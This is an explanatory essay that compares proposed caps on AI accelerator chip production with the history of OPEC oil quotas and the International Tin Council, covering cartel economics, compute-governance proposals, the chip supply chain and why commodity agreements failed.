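# A cap on AI chip output compared with oil and tin production quotas

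## What producer quotas are, and what a cap on AI chips would be

A production quota is a ceiling on how much of a good one producer may make or export in a given period. Oil producers have tried to restrain their combined output since the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, governments tried to manage the supply of tin, coffee, sugar, rubber and many other commodities, usually to steady or raise the price. More recently, researchers who fear the consequences of very capable AI have suggested limiting the output of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, so a ceiling on their production would slow AI development.

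In the World Bank's *New shocks, old tools*, John Baffes and Shane Streifel count nearly 30 international commodity agreements over the twentieth century, for goods from copper to cocoa. Most collapsed, and some ended after doing the limited job governments had created them to do. The only commodity-management arrangement still operating is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which dates from 1960. Whether a cap on AI chips would also fail depends on why earlier agreements collapsed and on how closely chipmaking resembles tin mining or oil production.

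### How a quota raises the price, and why members exceed it

Suppose ten identical producers of a metal each have costs of $10 a tonne. Buyers will take 100 tonnes in total at a price of $10 a tonne, and one tonne less for each dollar the price rises. If the ten compete without restraint, the price falls to about $10 and nobody makes a profit.

Now the ten producers agree to halve output, with a quota of 5 tonnes each. The price rises to $60 a tonne, and each producer makes a profit of $50 a tonne, or $250 in total. That $50 is a scarcity rent, the extra profit a seller earns because supply stays below what buyers would purchase.

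Then one member secretly produces a sixth tonne. Total output rises to 51 tonnes, the price falls to $59, and the cheat earns 6 × $49 = $294, which is $44 more than before. Each of the other nine loses $5, so the group is $1 worse off. If all ten add a tonne, the price drops to $50 and each earns $240, less than the $250 they earned under the quota. If every producer keeps adding output for as long as this raises its own profit, given what the others produce, total output reaches about 91 tonnes, the price falls to about $19, and each earns about $83.

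A producer that exceeds its quota keeps the whole margin on the extra tonne, while all the sellers share the loss from the lower price in proportion to what they sell, so a member with a tenth of the market bears a tenth of the loss. Producers gain less from cheating when there are fewer of them. With two producers instead of ten, each has a quota of 25 tonnes and earns $1,250, and an extra tonne adds only $24, or 2%, compared with 18% for each of ten producers. If all the producers then choose the output that suits them best, profits fall by about a ninth with two producers and by two thirds with ten.

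The $60 price also attracts producers outside the agreement. A mine with costs of $40 a tonne would have been worthless at $10 but is profitable at $60. Leakage is the share of a cut that outside producers replace, so if members cut 50 tonnes and outsiders add 20, leakage is 40%. Members also have good reason to fight each other over baselines. They usually calculate each quota as a percentage of a baseline, a reference level of output or capacity, so a higher baseline is worth money every year the quota lasts.

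### Cartels, commodity agreements and government caps

A producer cartel is a group of firms or states that agree to restrict output to raise or maintain the price. OPEC is the standard example. Its members are sovereign states, no court can enforce their quotas, and a state that pumps more than its quota risks only retaliation from the other members.

An international commodity agreement is a treaty that manages a commodity's price or supply, and its members often include importing states. According to World Bank research, the agreements before the Second World War typically included only producers, while later ones also included importers and covered about 65% of world production on average. The tin agreements relied on a buffer stock, backed by export controls. The stock's manager bought tin when the price fell towards an agreed floor and sold it when the price rose towards a ceiling.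 Such a manager needs cash when the price is low and metal when it is high, and can run out of either.

A government can also cap firms' output under its own law. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on projected legitimate use. A drug company that exceeds its quota breaks the law, and it cannot leave the arrangement the way a state can leave OPEC. The agency also does not aim to raise prices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses these drug quotas and OPEC as its two models for AI chips.

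An international cap on AI chips would have to work at two levels. A chipmaker would face a regulator with legal power over it, as a drug company does. Governments would face one another much as oil exporters do. Each could gain by letting its own firms make more chips than agreed, and no authority could force it to comply.

### From a design to a server

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia lay out an accelerator's circuits with specialised software and send the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies in factories called fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, note that one foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating.

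The fab begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch the exposed parts and deposit new material. They repeat these steps for months, building up the chips layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength can print features too small for older machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines. After the last layer, the fab tests the wafer and saws it into separate processors, some of which are defective.

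A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory chips stacked with connections running vertically through them. The three makers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A plant then joins the processor and several HBM stacks in a single unit, on a base with wiring dense enough to carry data between them at full speed. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it, CoWoS, dominates the market for frontier accelerators. After more testing, server makers mount the finished units on boards, add ordinary processors, networking, power supply and cooling, and ship the machines to data centres.

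Every accelerator of this type passes through all these steps, so a limit on any one of them (wafers, HBM stacks or CoWoS packages) would also limit the number of accelerators. A regulator could enforce the limit without closing a fab. Smartphone chips share some of the same processes, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that inspectors could easily tell the finished products apart, since current accelerators have a large amount of HBM and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

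### Who has proposed what

The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* has already argued that regulating the world's chip factories could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole brain on a computer, because cutting-edge factories are few, expensive and vulnerable to government action.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest version of the idea, a regulation that limits how much AI computing power the industry may produce each year. They call it a crude "compute quota" and present it as an option, but they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. Most of their discussion of the quota is critical. It would raise prices, which would most hurt buyers who already struggle to afford computing power. Chipmakers would invest less in new capacity, and since a fab takes years to build, lifting the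 quota might bring no extra chips for a long time. A government could also influence who gets the chips only by pricing some buyers out.

The metal example is consistent with their remark on profits. Producers often like output limits, because a limit can raise prices as a cartel would. But AI chipmaking is already concentrated, and its firms probably charge well above cost without a limit, so a further cut would more likely reduce their profits and make them steady opponents of the policy. In the metal example, once the ten producers are at 50 tonnes, a ceiling of 40 raises the price to $70 but lowers their joint profit from $2,500 to $2,400.

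As an alternative, Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips at the market price, then sell or lease them out at a chosen pace. In their illustration, the reserve reviews the state of safety every six months and may decide to fill only half of each order, holding the rest until at least the next review. They cite OPEC and the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve as signs that such a body is feasible. Its design is closer to the tin buffer stock, but its manager would respond to the speed of AI progress instead of the price. Because the reserve would pay even for the chips it held back, chipmakers would still have an incentive to build fabs. Sastry and colleagues concede that stored chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, and that the reserve would give great power to whoever ran it.

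Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the system most like oil production quotas. Countries or blocs would allot quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate them through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". They could revise the quotas as risks, demand, stockpiles and the geopolitical situation changed. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set level, and one that overproduced could lose the licence, be fined or be cut off from lithography machines and design software. Their examples of countries and blocs that would allot quotas are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The examples do not include China, though it also has chipmakers.

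The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full treaty text in November 2025, under which the United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. Chip production would continue as long as inspectors could track every new accelerator from fabrication until a declared data centre installed it, and would halt at any facility where tracking was impossible. A later paragraph allows the Executive Council to limit total annual production. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, but not to build a stockpile. Scher and colleagues worry about breakout, in which a state with a large surplus of chips leaves the agreement and builds a dangerous system before anyone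 can stop it.

The same draft includes a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. It favors letting production continue on the grounds that existing AI applications are valuable and monitoring can contain the danger.

Three of the same MIRI researchers had treated a halt more favourably some months earlier. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list a maximum number of chips among the things that fab inspectors could check, and outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. The moratorium's appeal is its simplicity, since rival states would have to confirm only that nobody was producing cutting-edge chips. The researchers rate the technology for verifying a fab shutdown as ready but expect fab inspections to need significant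 further work, so by that rating a cap of zero is easier to police than any other cap.

The moratorium is based on the premise that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and the authors accept that its effect depends on how soon it begins. In July 2025, they cited a forecast of a tenfold increase in AI computing power within two years. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten reported an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, all of which would keep running after a halt to new production.

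Actual numbers for a cap are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues. Neither proposal gives a figure, and Sastry and colleagues do not give one for their yearly quota. The only definite number is the moratorium's zero. Scher and colleagues do set other limits. They would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the basic calculations that make up training) and would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. But they leave the Executive Council to decide how many chips the world may make in a year, and total output is what commodity producers used to quarrel over.

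### Limits that are not output caps

Several policies with similar names restrict something other than chip output. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computing power used to develop any one AI system, but not the number of chips made. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, centres on tracking chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises it as a joint US-Chinese regime that would follow 98.5% of chips into monitored facilities.

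Export limits are the policy most likely to be confused with a cap on output, because they also can set numerical limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), would let roughly 20 close allies buy freely and limit buyers elsewhere to 50,000 graphics processors per country, or 100,000 under a special agreement between governments. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In early 2026 it drafted a replacement that, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, would have given it authority over nearly all global shipments of advanced American accelerators. According to an analysis from Fudan University, licensing would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, and the administration withdrew the draft before formally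 issuing it.

None of this caps production. The country limits of 2025 left sales within the United States and to its allies unrestricted, so a chip that could not be sold to one country could be sold to another or at home. Under present conditions it would find a buyer quickly, since AI chip manufacturing is now becoming the tightest constraint on the growth of computing power, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. An output cap would limit the total number of chips, not just who gets them, and it would have an effect only if it were set below what the fabs could otherwise make.

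### The argument that a chip cap could hold

Advocates of a cap or a halt rely heavily on the unusual features of chipmaking. Their argument has four steps if it starts with the record of commodity quotas.

1. Commodity quotas failed because members overproduced, outsiders added supply, members quarrelled over their shares and buyers resisted.
2. These troubles arose because there were many producers, because new ones could enter easily, because the purpose was a higher price, and because buyers wanted the opposite of what sellers wanted.
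3. Leading-edge chipmaking for the sake of safety lacks these features. A handful of firms control it, newcomers need many years, the purpose is to avert a danger, and the buyers' governments share that danger.
4. A cap on AI chips could therefore hold where quotas on oil and tin did not.

The third step has the most written support, at least for its first half. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that halting production is feasible because so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and EUV suppliers exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chips below 20. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the 2025 book on AI extinction risk *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls stopping the production of new AI chips simple and says even an advanced country would probably need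 more than a decade to copy the supply chain. Scher and colleagues add the caveat that China has an emerging domestic supply chain.

These claims are mostly about what inspectors could see and what engineers could switch off. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, and commodity agreements failed largely because of such frictions. Having few fabs makes cheating easier to detect, but it does not by itself give governments a reason to stop cheating, or to stay in the agreement once they have built up their own industry.

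The move from the third step to the fourth also assumes that the second lists every cause of collapse, which it probably does not. The World Bank paper attributes the collapse of many agreements to outside production and quota violations, but also to high prices that drove consumers to substitutes, a cause the four steps omit. The nearest substitute for an AI chip is a better algorithm, which gets the same result from fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so their draft agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware.

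## How oil and tin quotas worked and why they failed

OPEC had no quotas when five oil-exporting states founded it in 1960. Venezuela, then its largest producer, proposed limiting supply as the Texas Railroad Commission had done with Texas oil wells since the 1930s. According to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025), the other members preferred to bargain with the multinational oil companies over price. They could hardly have restricted output anyway, because the companies decided how much to pump until governments took control in the 1970s.

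The price shock of 1973 did not come from quotas either. OPEC members raised the posted price, an official figure on which oil companies paid tax and royalties, from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel, and Arab producers embargoed the United States and some other countries. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Jeff Colgan considers this perhaps the only time OPEC has significantly affected the oil market. Prices more than doubled again in 1979 and 1980, after the Iranian revolution. Buyers then used less oil, and companies expanded production in Alaska, the Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea. OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in the early 1970s to under 30% in 1983.

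By 1982 OPEC's members had much more capacity than they could use without pushing the price down, and that year they began to assign one another formal quotas. Ministers set the quotas in barrels per day at OPEC's meetings. They decide by consensus, which in effect gives each state a veto.

### Four tests of whether OPEC restrains its members

A cartel has to hold its members' output below what they would otherwise produce. Colgan, a political scientist, looked for signs of this in production figures. He avoided prices because prices and quotas can affect each other. A low oil price may lead ministers to cut quotas, which may then raise the price.

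Colgan first compared each new member's output in the five years before it joined OPEC with its output in the five years after, setting output in the year of joining at 100. If membership restrained production, growth should have slowed, but on average it continued at almost the same rate.

Colgan then checked compliance and found that the group produced more than its combined quota 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Algeria exceeded its own quota in every month, the United Arab Emirates (which has since left OPEC) in 96% of months and Saudi Arabia in 82%. Even Iran, which had the best record, exceeded its quota in 72% of months. Colgan used production figures from the US Energy Information Administration because members that overproduce have a reason to misreport. The nine main members produced on average 10% more than their quotas allowed. This excess of 1.8 million barrels a day was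 more than Libya's output in 2009. The size of the excess is less certain than its frequency, as Smith (2008), whom Colgan cites, estimated 4% for a different period.

A member could exceed its quota and still adjust its output when the quota changed, so Colgan also compared monthly changes in quotas with monthly changes in output. For the nine members together, quota changes accounted for at most 1.8% of the variation in output changes. When the combined quota fell by 100 barrels a day, output in the same month fell by about 15 on average. This response is statistically distinguishable from zero for the group, but among individual members only for Algeria and Libya. Colgan acknowledges that the comparison would miss output changes that members made before a meeting because they expected a new quota.

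To get around that problem, Colgan looked at three decades of output from 42 oil-producing states. He calculated each state's depletion rate, the share of its proven reserves that it pumps in a year. A state that restrains production should have a low rate, whether it obeys a quota or leaves fields undeveloped. OPEC members had rates about four percentage points lower than those of other producers. But they also tended to have more oil per inhabitant, so their governments could pay their bills without pumping at full speed, and many were risky places to invest. Once Colgan allowed for these and other differences, the gap shrank to about 0.7 points, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

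### Levi's objections and Colgan's reply

Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought this conclusion too strong. In *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, he points out that states that join OPEC probably differ from those that do not. A country is most likely to consider joining when its oil production is taking off, so even if production grows steadily after it joins, it might have grown faster outside OPEC.

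Widespread cheating also proves little, because ministers can allow for it when they set quotas. If they want 25 million barrels a day and expect members to exceed their quotas by 10%, they can set quotas that total about 22.7 million. Colgan concedes this in his paper. Levi found the weak link between quota changes and output changes more persuasive than the cheating.

Levi was most interested in the comparison of depletion rates. Colgan treats a poor investment climate as a separate reason for low output. But a government that has decided to underinvest in oil has less need to attract investors, so the poor climate may be partly a result of restraint. Adjusting for it would then remove some of the effect Colgan was looking for. Levi doesn't show that this happened, only that Colgan's method could not detect it.

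They also disagreed about how to treat a small and uncertain gap. If OPEC membership had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as Colgan's, in the same direction, a little under a quarter of the time. Political scientists usually want stronger evidence before they claim an effect, but Levi argues that an oil trader or a minister would be unwise to act as though the effect were zero.

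In Levi and Colgan's *Does OPEC Matter?*, a follow-up post, Colgan doubted that most members were underinvesting on purpose. Leaders in Nigeria, Ecuador, Venezuela and Iraq had repeatedly said they wanted to produce more, and they needed the revenue. He had also calculated that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than his model predicted from their circumstances, a gap of 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009, or about 2% of the world market. If the gap were real, he thought it would raise the long-run price by a few percentage points at most. Levi responded that an average over several decades can hide larger cuts in particular years, and that Gulf members could be holding back output even if Nigeria or Ecuador was producing as much as it could.

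Little in the exchange challenges the finding that most members do not keep to their quotas. The papers still disagree about whether OPEC has lowered its members' output even modestly, and whether any restraint comes from the organisation or from a few rich members acting for themselves.

### Where oil producers did hold back

Saudi Arabia is the clearest case of real restraint. In 1982 it agreed to act as swing producer, varying its output to support the price while other members pumped more steadily. Its production and market share fell sharply. In 1985 it gave up the role and raised output, and by April 1986 oil sold for less than $8 a barrel. A fall of that size is hard to explain unless Saudi restraint had been holding the price up.

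The depletion rates are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Colgan's separate estimate of the gap for Saudi Arabia was 1.6 percentage points, more than double that for the other members, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. He sees this as possible evidence of a dominant producer pursuing its own interest. Saudi Arabia has also changed its goals to suit its own interests. It sought a higher price until 1985, sought a larger market share in 1985 and 1986, and sought to provide emergency supply after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. An agreement that depends on one member's cuts can support a price for years, but it ends when that member is no longer willing to lose sales.

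Oil exporters have made larger joint cuts since 2009, the last year in Colgan's comparison of quotas with output. In 2016 OPEC and ten other producers, including Russia, formed an alliance called OPEC+ and agreed to cut output by 1.8 million barrels a day. When demand collapsed during the pandemic in 2020, the alliance cut 9.7 million barrels a day. Producers would have stopped pumping some of that oil anyway, because they had no buyers for it.

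The cuts of 4.6 million barrels a day that OPEC+ had made by June 2023 are better evidence that members withheld oil they could have produced. Members began to reverse the cuts in April 2025, and the World Bank says the returning oil helped lower the price to between $60 and $70 a barrel.

Even these cuts did not keep prices as high as they had been earlier. American output, mostly from shale, rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 13 million in 2024. In 2014 OPEC tried to drive shale producers out of the market by pumping more. Oil fell below $30 a barrel by January 2016, but the producers cut their costs and survived. In 2024, with non-OPEC supply holding the price down, oil averaged less than $80 a barrel.

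### How the tin agreements worked

The tin agreements attempted more than OPEC did. Producing and consuming countries ran them together through the International Tin Council, which promised miners a minimum price and buyers a maximum one. There were six successive agreements from 1956 to 1985. *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) describes in detail how they worked.

Producing countries together held 1,000 votes on the Council, and consuming countries held another 1,000. Each group divided its votes among its members by market share. At the start, the members accounted for around 90% of world tin mine production but only about half of consumption.

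The Council divided the range between its floor and ceiling prices into three bands. The manager of the buffer stock could buy tin in the lowest band and had to buy at the floor. He could sell in the highest band and had to sell at the ceiling. In the middle band he stayed out of the market. If the Council had chosen the range well, he would buy in slumps, sell in booms and make a profit.

Consumer governments refused to pay for the stock, so producers financed it alone, in cash or metal, up to the equivalent of 20,000 tonnes, about seven weeks of world mine production in 1960. The fourth agreement allowed voluntary contributions from consumers, but only France and the Netherlands made any.

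A stock of this size could not absorb a long surplus. If mines produced 10,000 tonnes a year more than buyers wanted at the floor price, a manager with enough cash to buy 20,000 tonnes would run out in two years. The Council therefore also had export controls, which limited how much tin each producing member could ship abroad. Together, the stock and the controls kept the market price from falling below the floor before 1985, except for two brief periods.

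Consumers benefited less from the arrangement. To defend the ceiling, the manager had to sell tin he had bought at the floor. When export controls helped support the price in a slump, he bought less tin, so he had too little to sell when the price rose. The price broke through the ceiling more often than through the floor, and consumers came to see export controls as a way of raising prices at their expense.

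The system was also much safer when prices were rising than when they were falling. If the Council was slow to notice a rising trend, the manager would sell all his tin at the ceiling and the price would keep rising, but he would be left with cash and a profit. If it was slow to notice a falling trend, he would spend all his cash at the floor and be left with metal that was losing value. Only export controls could then support the price. Prices trended upwards in the early years, and the agreements made money for their members.

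### From surplus to default

The trend changed towards the end of the 1970s. From 1978 to 1983 the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more tin metal than it consumed, even though export controls were in force. That surplus equalled more than seven months of world consumption at the 1980 rate.

Demand for tin had been flat for decades. The world used 174,000 tonnes in 1929 and 175,000 in 1980, while use of most other metals grew enormously. High prices encouraged buyers to use less tin or switch to substitutes such as aluminium. In six large consuming countries, tinplate's share of tin use fell from 39% in 1976 to 28% in 1986. Slow industrial growth also contributed, and Rogers warns against explaining the stagnation by price alone. By 1990 there was little sign that a much lower price had attracted new buyers.

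The Council did not control all of the tin supply. Brazil was becoming a major producer and never joined. The United States decided it no longer needed its large strategic stockpile, and between 1962 and 1989 it sold 183,706 tonnes of tin, more than a year of world production.

The International Tin Council could have lowered its price range, but producers wanted a floor high enough to increase their export earnings. Since 1970, the stated aims of the tin agreements had also included higher export earnings for developing countries. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry judged that when the sixth agreement began in 1982, the price was considerably higher than it would have been in a free market.

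The sixth agreement also had the weakest membership. The United States, which had belonged to the fifth, did not join, and neither did Bolivia, a high-cost producer, or the Eastern Bloc countries. The fifth agreement had ended with 49,385 tonnes of tin in its buffer stock and passed about half of it to the sixth. The new rules let the buffer stock manager hold up to 62,823 tonnes in total, but he started with a lot of tin and little cash.

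So he borrowed, pledging his tin as security. Banks would lend 70% to 75% of its value, and he used the money to buy more tin, pledged that as well, and borrowed again. At 75%, tin worth £100 million supports a loan of £75 million, the tin bought with that loan supports another £56 million, and so on. At the limit, the borrower holds £400 million of tin and owes £300 million, so a 25% fall in the price wipes out the £100 million he started with.

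The manager also found a way around the limit of 62,823 tonnes, which blocked further purchases. In a deal known as a "special borrow", a dealer bought tin for immediate delivery and sold it forward on the Council's behalf. The tin left the market, but the dealer still owned it, so it did not count towards the limit. The Council paid only interest and commission. It left these deals out of its published statistics, and Rogers suspects even some government delegates on the Council did not understand how much it owed. In June 1985 the British government asked the London Metal Exchange to warn its members against lending the Council more. The exchange did not act on the request, and many banks and dealers assumed governments would cover the Council's debts.

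On 24 October 1985 the Council ran out of money and stopped supporting the tin price. McFadden, in *The Collapse of Tin*, reports that the Council had borrowed more than £900 million. Rogers puts the debts it left at over £300 million. The figures may measure different things, since lenders held tin as security for part of what they were owed. Member governments had not approved more funds, and they denied legal responsibility for the debts.

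Tin had traded at £8,330 a tonne the day before. Within weeks the price fell to £6,000, and it later dropped below £4,000. Many Bolivian mines closed, and the London Metal Exchange did not resume trading in tin until June 1989.

### What failed in the finances and what failed in the output controls

The default on 24 October was a financial failure. A public body had promised to buy tin at a fixed price without enough capital to do so, and had borrowed against tin whose value depended on its own purchases. Exchange rates partly affected the timing. Anderson and Gilbert (1988), whom Rogers cites, suggest that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising against the pound. Rogers also thinks a less ingenious manager would have failed sooner and with much smaller debts.

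The financial failure stemmed from a surplus that export controls had not removed. The controls restricted only members, while the high price they supported encouraged Brazilian miners to expand and buyers to use less tin. The controls also kept expensive mines open by preventing cheaper producers from taking their sales. In the 1970s the costliest producers spent three times as much per tonne as the cheapest. The buffer stock hid the surplus by taking unsold metal off the market. Without it, the price would probably have fallen years earlier and forced some mines to close.

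In 1987 the Association of Tin Producing Countries introduced export quotas with no buffer stock. Its scheme gives some idea of how output controls perform alone. Brazil stayed outside as an observer but agreed to respect the quotas. From 1986 to 1988 the world consumed about 45,000 tonnes more newly mined tin than it produced, stocks fell, and the price recovered. The quotas were only part of the reason, because low prices had already driven many high-cost mines out of business.

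The recovery soon brought back the old problems. A price surge in 1989 encouraged production, and stocks grew from 33,200 to 43,200 tonnes over the scheme's third period. Smugglers took tin out, especially from Brazil. The governments of Bolivia and Indonesia wanted to keep mines open even at very low prices, to protect jobs and earn foreign exchange.

A cap on AI chip production would not require anyone to defend a price, so the Tin Council's bankruptcy is a poor guide to how the cap might fail. The weaknesses of the export controls are more relevant.

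### The wider record

Oil and tin are two cartel cases out of many, and both lasted unusually long. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of price-fixing by private firms. Average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the studies and was about five years overall. Among 42 international cartels that American and European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted one year, about twice as many lasted four to six, and some lasted much longer. In the larger samples, between 12% and 37% of cartels survived for ten years or more.

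Five years is not obviously short for a cartel, since more than 60% of new American firms also disappear within five years of entering a market. Cartels also often re-form after they break up. Copper producers formed five between 1888 and 1968, and the fifth lasted 19 years. But Levenstein and Suslow warn that a cartel can exist on paper without affecting the price, so a cartel that lasted a long time did not necessarily succeed. Their samples may also be unrepresentative, because prosecutors selected some of the cartels and historians picked others because they were interesting.

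Studies of why cartels end disagree more than the review's conclusion suggests. Levenstein and Suslow consider entry by new producers and changed conditions a bigger threat than cheating. They rely mainly on 19 industry case studies covering 50 cartel episodes. They also report figures from broader samples by Eckbo (1976), Griffin (1989) and Suslow (2005), which group cheating and open disagreement together.

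| Sample | Episodes | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitutes | War and other outside shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | not given |
| Griffin (causes can overlap) | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow (a further 18% ended through antitrust action) | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% |
| Case studies | 50 | cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | just over a third | about a quarter, including legal action |

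In the broader samples, problems among members ended at least as many cartels as new producers entering the market did. In the case studies, secret cheating ended only three of the 50 episodes, while about a quarter ended because members could not agree on terms, often after demand had shifted or a new producer had asked for a share. If that pattern holds generally, better monitoring would solve the less common of these two problems.

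Levenstein and Suslow leave out state-run cartels such as OPEC because governments have aims besides profit and other means of enforcement. The World Bank's survey covers agreements closer to a treaty on chips. It lists 22 non-oil agreements and cartels from before or during the Second World War and seven from after it.

A few of these agreements ended without failing. After the First World War, an association of copper exporters sold off surplus stocks in an orderly way and dissolved in 1924. A tin pool with two exporting members did the same. In both world wars, Britain bought wool from Australia, New Zealand and South Africa under schemes that kept prices steady and supplied wool for military uniforms. The World Bank notes that the early successes tended to have a limited scope and few members. The outbreak of the Second World War ended at least four other arrangements, for aluminium,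 copper, timber and beef, while they were still supporting or steadying prices.

Many other commodity agreements failed because producers outside them increased output. Britain restricted rubber exports from Malaya and Ceylon in 1922, but the higher price encouraged planters elsewhere, which eroded Britain's share of the market. Brazil grew more than 85% of the world's coffee when it began limiting supply in 1905. By 1940, after three decades of such schemes and the destruction of large stocks, its share had fallen to 55%. Rising output from non-members also broke the sugar agreement of 1931.

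Some agreements failed for reasons specific to them. A wheat agreement in 1933 collapsed within a year, after a bumper harvest that nobody monitored well. A copper cartel raised prices, and a buyers' strike contributed to its end in 1932. The cocoa agreement of 1972 did not include the largest producer or the largest consumer, and it quickly used up its money. The rubber agreement of 1979 tied its price range to Asian currencies. When those currencies crashed in the late 1990s, the price of rubber in those currencies rose, and the rules required the manager to sell rubber into a weak market.

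The post-war agreements also did not reliably steady prices, which was their official purpose. Prices were less volatile during the agreements than outside them for tin and wheat, more volatile for sugar, and about the same for the other commodities. These comparisons do not isolate the agreements' effect, because governments tended to negotiate agreements in troubled times.

### The causes of failure

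The case for a chip cap attributes the failure of commodity quotas to overproduction by members, outside supply, quarrels over shares and resistance from buyers. The evidence supports these causes unequally and adds others. Roughly in order of how well the record supports them, the causes are:

1. Producers outside the agreement added supply. This happened in oil, tin, rubber, coffee and sugar, usually because the agreement had raised the price.
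2. Members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. The Tin Council kept its floor too high after demand had weakened, and failed bargaining ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes in the case studies.
3. Buyers economised or found substitutes, as they did with both oil and tin. This weakened agreements slowly and seldom ended one by itself.
4. Members exceeded their quotas. In OPEC this was almost constant, yet the organisation survived it.
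5. One large member made most of the cuts and then stopped. The evidence is strong but comes mainly from one case, Saudi Arabia in 1985.
6. The agreement ran out of money. This destroyed the tin agreement and crippled the one for cocoa, but it threatens only schemes that buy stocks to support a price.

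## A few producers, and how they would divide a cap

In the metal example, a producer profits much less from exceeding its quota when there are two producers than when there are ten. Some steps in making an accelerator have just one or two important firms, so the parties to a chip cap should have less reason to overproduce than oil exporters do. They would still have to agree on how to divide the permitted total. A long dispute over that question helped drive one of the largest members out of OPEC+ in 2026.

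### Who makes what in 2026

TSMC dominates the manufacture of processors. In the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. Another research firm, Counterpoint, put TSMC's share at 75% in the third quarter, as reported by Lahiri, in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*

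These rankings cover all contract chipmaking, including power-control chips made on old, cheap processes, and they count revenue instead of wafers. Intel has leading-edge fabs but does not appear near the top because it mostly makes chips of its own design. TSMC's lead would probably be larger if the rankings covered only leading-edge chips. Its 3-nanometre lines, one generation behind its newest, ran at full capacity in the third quarter. Samsung still needed to get more working chips from each wafer on its newest process to win more orders.

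The three HBM makers' market shares change quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). One quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58% and the other two had 21% each. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. China's CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), and would be the obvious Chinese party to a limit on HBM.

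ASML, the only seller of EUV machines, sold 17 of them in the third quarter for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

| Step | Main firms, with share of revenue where available | Governments over them |
|---|---|---|
| Processors (all contract chipmaking, Q2 2026) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
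| Processors made mostly in-house | Intel | United States |
| HBM (Q2 2026) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominant; Samsung and Intel have processes of their own | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Netherlands |

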